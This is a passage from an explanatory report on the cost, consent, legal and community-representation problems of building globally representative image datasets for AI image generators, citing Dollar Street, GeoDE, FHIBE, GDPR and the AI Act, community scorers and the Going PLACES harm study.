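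Such claims belong to a whole people, so one dancer's signature on a consent form is not enough to permit adding a dance to a dataset. The claims also conflict with the usual practice of releasing datasets that anyone can copy. A community might let a museum display a photograph but refuse its use in a model that can generate many variations of it. The collector then has to find out who may speak for the community, and its members may disagree about that.

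### What 2.34 million pictures would take

Suppose a developer wants 600 pictures of each of 20 everyday subjects in each of 195 countries. The figure of 600 is near the top of the range that Verma and colleagues estimated for recognisable faces and artistic styles. The total is

$$195 \times 20 \times 600 = 2{,}340{,}000$$

or 12,000 pictures per country. This is about 0.04 percent of the size of LAION-5B, so the developer would still have to give these pictures extra weight in training. The plan also treats India as a single place. Dividing every country into five regions and every region into four faiths would raise the total to 46.8 million, and for many of the combinations there would be hardly anyone to photograph.

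Two existing collections show how far away this is. The last row assumes that each spread its pictures evenly.

| | Dollar Street | GeoDE |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 38,479 | 61,940 |
| Kinds of object or topic | 289 | 40 |
| Coverage | 63 countries | 6 regions, mostly 19 countries |
| Photographers | Professionals and volunteers | More than 4,500 paid workers |
| Pictures per object and country | About 2 | About 80 |

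Dollar Street's photographers visited homes and recorded each household's income. For GeoDE, the company Appen asked workers to photograph objects around them with their phones. Each picture had to be well lit, with the object filling at least a quarter of it and, if possible, no people. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that commissioning pictures removes a bias of the web, where people post exciting things and leave out mundane ones. For example, the stoves in GeoDE look more used than those in ImageNet.

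The instructions also caused problems. Workers at first sent too few images of stoves, so the researchers redefined a stove as any electric, gas or induction cooking surface. Read literally, this definition leaves out wood and charcoal stoves, which are common in some of the places the collection was meant to cover. Keeping people out of the images protects their privacy, but it also excludes how people dress and nearly every religious rite.

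Pictures from Dollar Street and GeoDE are poor substitutes for each other. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 250 Dollar Street pictures and tested it on the rest of Dollar Street. A classifier trained on GeoDE needed 3,000 pictures to do as well on the same test. When the test used GeoDE pictures instead, a classifier trained on all 4,788 suitable Dollar Street pictures did worse than one trained on 250 from GeoDE. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that a GeoDE picture is worth more. The result also suggests that two careful attempts to show the world's household objects produced noticeably different pictures.

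Each GeoDE picture cost $1.08, not counting the researchers' time. At that price, 2.34 million pictures would cost about $2.5 million, which a large AI company could afford. Finding the photographers may be harder. The GeoDE team chose its countries partly by where Appen already had workers, and its main African countries were Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa. A company with no contacts in Chad would have to find some before it could buy pictures there.

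### Who takes the pictures

Gathering existing photographs from the web is cheaper, and Naggita and colleagues tested how well this would work for Africa. They searched Flickr for the names of 54 African countries, collected pictures from 2004 to 2022, and used the location data attached to some of them. For comparison, they did the same for four European countries with populations similar to those of four African ones.

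Switzerland had 129,518 photographs with location data, while Sierra Leone, which has about the same number of people, had 7,303. São Tomé and Príncipe had 776. Sierra Leone's total for all subjects is below the 12,000 that the plan above requires. Searching by country name was also unreliable. More than half of the photographs with location data in the results for "Chad" came from the United States and about 5 percent came from Chad, presumably because Chad is also a man's name.

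The researchers sampled 2,000 pictures from each of the eight matched countries and looked up where the photographers said they lived. In this sample, foreigners had taken 2.7 times as many pictures as locals in Sierra Leone and 4.4 times as many in Djibouti, while locals had taken more than foreigners in Switzerland, Finland and Cyprus. Across all the located photographs, foreigners had taken more than locals in Switzerland too, but only 1.4 times as many, compared with 4.3 times in Sierra Leone. The method counts emigrants visiting home as foreigners, which could explain some of the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it.

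About 90 percent of the sampled pictures from both continents showed public places. A visitor can photograph a mosque from the street but seldom sees a family praying at home. Homes are also a small share of the European pictures on Flickr, but Europe has so many more pictures that a tenth of them is still a usable number.

Copyright reduces the supply further. Around 80 percent of the African pictures carried Flickr's default notice, "All Rights Reserved". If that share holds for Sierra Leone, about 1,400 of the country's located photographs have a more permissive licence.

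### A licence is not consent

Even a free licence covers only the photographer's rights, and the person in the picture has usually not signed any agreement. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of data used in fairness research, criticises the habit of treating Creative Commons licences as permission for everything, including the use of people's faces.

In 2019, IBM tried to make face data more diverse by releasing Diversity in Faces, a set of about a million Flickr photographs with Creative Commons licences, to help researchers make face recognition fairer. NBC News then found people in the photographs who did not know that IBM was using their pictures. *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020) calls the dataset non-consensual and argues that informed consent is meaningless unless it is given beforehand.

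In the other case, Google wanted its face-unlock feature to work for people with darker skin. The New York Daily News reported that contractors had targeted homeless people in Atlanta, among others, and offered $5 gift cards for face scans. Some contractors said their managers had told them to hide that they were recording people's faces. Google suspended the collection.

In both cases, the companies were trying to fix a real shortage of images, and people from underrepresented groups bore the burden. Xiang and colleagues warn that collecting more pictures of marginalised people can make them feel more watched. They also show that more pictures are not always the best fix. Three face-recognition systems did worse on people who use she/her pronouns, which the researchers traced to the greater variety of these people's hairstyles. A developer could therefore work on how the system handles hair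 before collecting more women's faces.

### What European law allows

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars organisations from processing data that reveal religious beliefs or racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. An ordinary photograph does not automatically fall under this rule, but a label that gives the person's faith does. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that the rule also covers data that reveal such facts indirectly, so it could apply to a caption like "my family at the gurdwara". An auditor who wants to show that Sikhs are missing from a dataset may therefore need a legal basis for recording who in it is Sikh.

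The EU's AI Act addresses this problem for some systems, and lawmakers changed the relevant rule in 2026. The European Commission had proposed letting providers and deployers of all AI systems and models process special-category data to detect and correct bias, according to a document on the Austrian Parliament's website. National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities asked lawmakers in January 2026 to allow such processing only where strictly necessary and to limit its scope clearly. The May 2026 compromise restored the strict necessity test, according to Digital Watch's *EU reaches provisional deal on targeted AI Act changes*.

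The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adds an Article 4a to the AI Act. It took effect on 27 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. The article's first paragraph, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, lets providers of high-risk systems process such data exceptionally, and only as far as strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The law firm DLA Piper explains that one condition is that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not achieve this purpose.

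The Act's high-risk uses include hiring and law enforcement but not general image generation, so the first paragraph does not by itself allow the maker of a general image generator to record people's religions. A separate package of changes to the GDPR was still going through the legislature at the start of July 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026), another law firm. Explicit consent remains the clearest route to collecting pictures of people labelled with their faith or ethnicity.

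### What consent costs

FHIBE, which took this route, has 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Participants agreed in advance to specific uses, and the median payment was 12 times the local minimum wage for the time spent. They can withdraw at any time and keep their pay, and Sony AI then tries to replace their pictures. Few earlier collections did as much. Dollar Street also obtained consent, but did not give AI development as the purpose.

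The pictures in Sony AI's FHIBE dataset cost an average of $10.75 each, about ten times as much as GeoDE's pictures of objects. Sony AI collected 28,703 pictures and released 10,318, so each released picture cost about $30. At that rate, 2.34 million pictures would cost $70 million. Legal advice, quality checks and software added about $450,000 in fixed costs, and 25 staff members worked on FHIBE at least part-time over two to three years.

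The table compares where FHIBE's pictures come from, in percent, with COCO, the older web collection, and with the world's population in rounded figures.

| Region | FHIBE | COCO | World population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 44.7 | 3.0 | 19 |
| Asia and Oceania | 40.6 | 11.4 | 60 |
| Europe | 4.4 | 34.2 | 9 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4.2 | 3.1 | 8 |
| North America | 6.0 | 48.3 | 5 |

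Overrepresenting Africa makes sense for a dataset meant to reveal errors, because a test needs enough pictures of each group to measure them. But Latin America is still underrepresented by half. Although the project was well funded and paid people properly, only 0.3 percent of its pictures come from low-income economies.

Some of the safeguards would cause problems in a collection about places and faiths. Sony AI used an image generator to paint over bystanders who had not consented, which works for someone in the background of a street but not for the crowd at a festival. It also asked participants to avoid landmarks because of possible intellectual property claims, a rule that would exclude famous temples. The people in FHIBE tend to be close to the camera and in the middle of the picture, so the dataset has less visual variety than web collections.

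Sony AI built FHIBE to test models and reduce their bias, and its participants agreed to that use. A developer could not assume that they had also agreed to have their pictures used to train an image generator. Withdrawing consent would also be less effective after such training, because deleting a picture from a dataset does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

Collecting less data can also do harm. Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* describes developers who stopped checking their models for bias because they had no ethically collected data to check them with.

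### Who decides whether a picture is right?

A collection that includes groups in the right proportions and has full consent can still show a group in a way its members dislike. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) presents a way for communities to set the standard for how they are shown. The researchers worked with three disability organisations: one for people with impaired vision and one for people of short stature, both in Kenya, and one for little people in the United States. The method could also be used for faiths and peoples, but nobody has yet shown that it works for them.

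Each organisation collected 400 photographs showing how its members want to appear, with detailed captions. The researchers used 100 of the captions as prompts for three image models, and one leader from the organisation rated the 300 resulting images from 1 to 5. They then trained an AI model on these ratings to predict how the leader would rate new images. The table shows how closely different scorers' rankings of new images matched the leader's (0 is no agreement, 1 is perfect).

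| Scorer | Impaired vision, Kenya | Short stature, Kenya | Little people, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| LLaVAScore, the best general scorer overall | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Community Scorer | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The Community Scorers' lead over LLaVAScore was not statistically significant in any of the three communities after correction for multiple comparisons. The scorers were more clearly useful as filters. They let through 20 to 50 percent of the images that the leaders had rated bad, while an untrained version of the same AI model let through 95 to 100 percent. The scorers kept 69 to 90 percent of the good images.

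None of the three mixes for the place of worship matches what the leaders wanted. The Kenyan organisation for people with impaired vision asked for pictures of blind students in class alongside sighted ones, because many people in Kenya think that educating blind children is pointless. Its leader would rate such a picture highly even if the braille device looked slightly wrong. The leader was judging how the group should appear, which may differ from how it typically appears. A religious community might likewise prefer pictures of its charity work to an accurate sample of its members' week.

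The scorers are less suited to detecting when an image leaves out a disability, because they had few such examples to learn from. The researchers screened out offensive images before the rating began, to spare the leaders from seeing them, and they counted images that left out the disability altogether as offensive.

### When members of a community disagree

The researchers deliberately relied on one rater to respect the organisation's choice of representative, and the Kenyan leader had consulted more than 50 people over three months. But a single score cannot show that a third of the members disagreed. When the leader rated some of the images again six months later, agreement with the first round was only moderate, at 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The scorer's agreement with the leader was 0.24 on the same scale.

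*Going PLACES* collected judgments from a wider group. At least 524 people from four universities submitted 26,139 pairs of prompts and images that they considered harmful. University staff checked the submissions, but each began as one student's opinion. A participant in Karnataka, in southern India, objected that "bride in Indian marriage" produced only North Indian ceremonies, but someone in Punjab might have found the same images accurate. Another submission reported an image of a Christian choir singing carols outside a mosque in Hyderabad as harmful, though other residents might see a friendly gesture. The project did not measure how many people in each place would agree with a complaint.

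The participants were also all students, so they were younger and better educated than their neighbours and had probably seen more Western media. Their complaints can still reveal mistakes that outsiders would miss. The prompt "a religious Indian", for instance, produced only Hindu imagery, which a Western auditor checking for too many churches might have counted as correct.

This work is demanding for the people involved. The students in *Going PLACES* spent weeks trying to get models to produce harmful images and were paid an average of $120 to $150. The project budgeted for a counsellor in Punjab, and about 39 percent of the students there used the service. The disability organisations each committed three to four months in return for financial support. Covering 1,000 communities in the same way would take 400,000 captioned photographs and 300,000 ratings.

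How participants benefit depends on the terms of the project. The disability organisations decide who may use their photographs and under what licence, and each has a scorer trained on its own standards, so they benefit even if no company changes its model. The students' work became a public dataset of prompts, which will help them mainly if developers fix the failures they found. Most majority groups never have to do this work, since a Christian in Ohio, for example, can already generate an image of a recognisable church.
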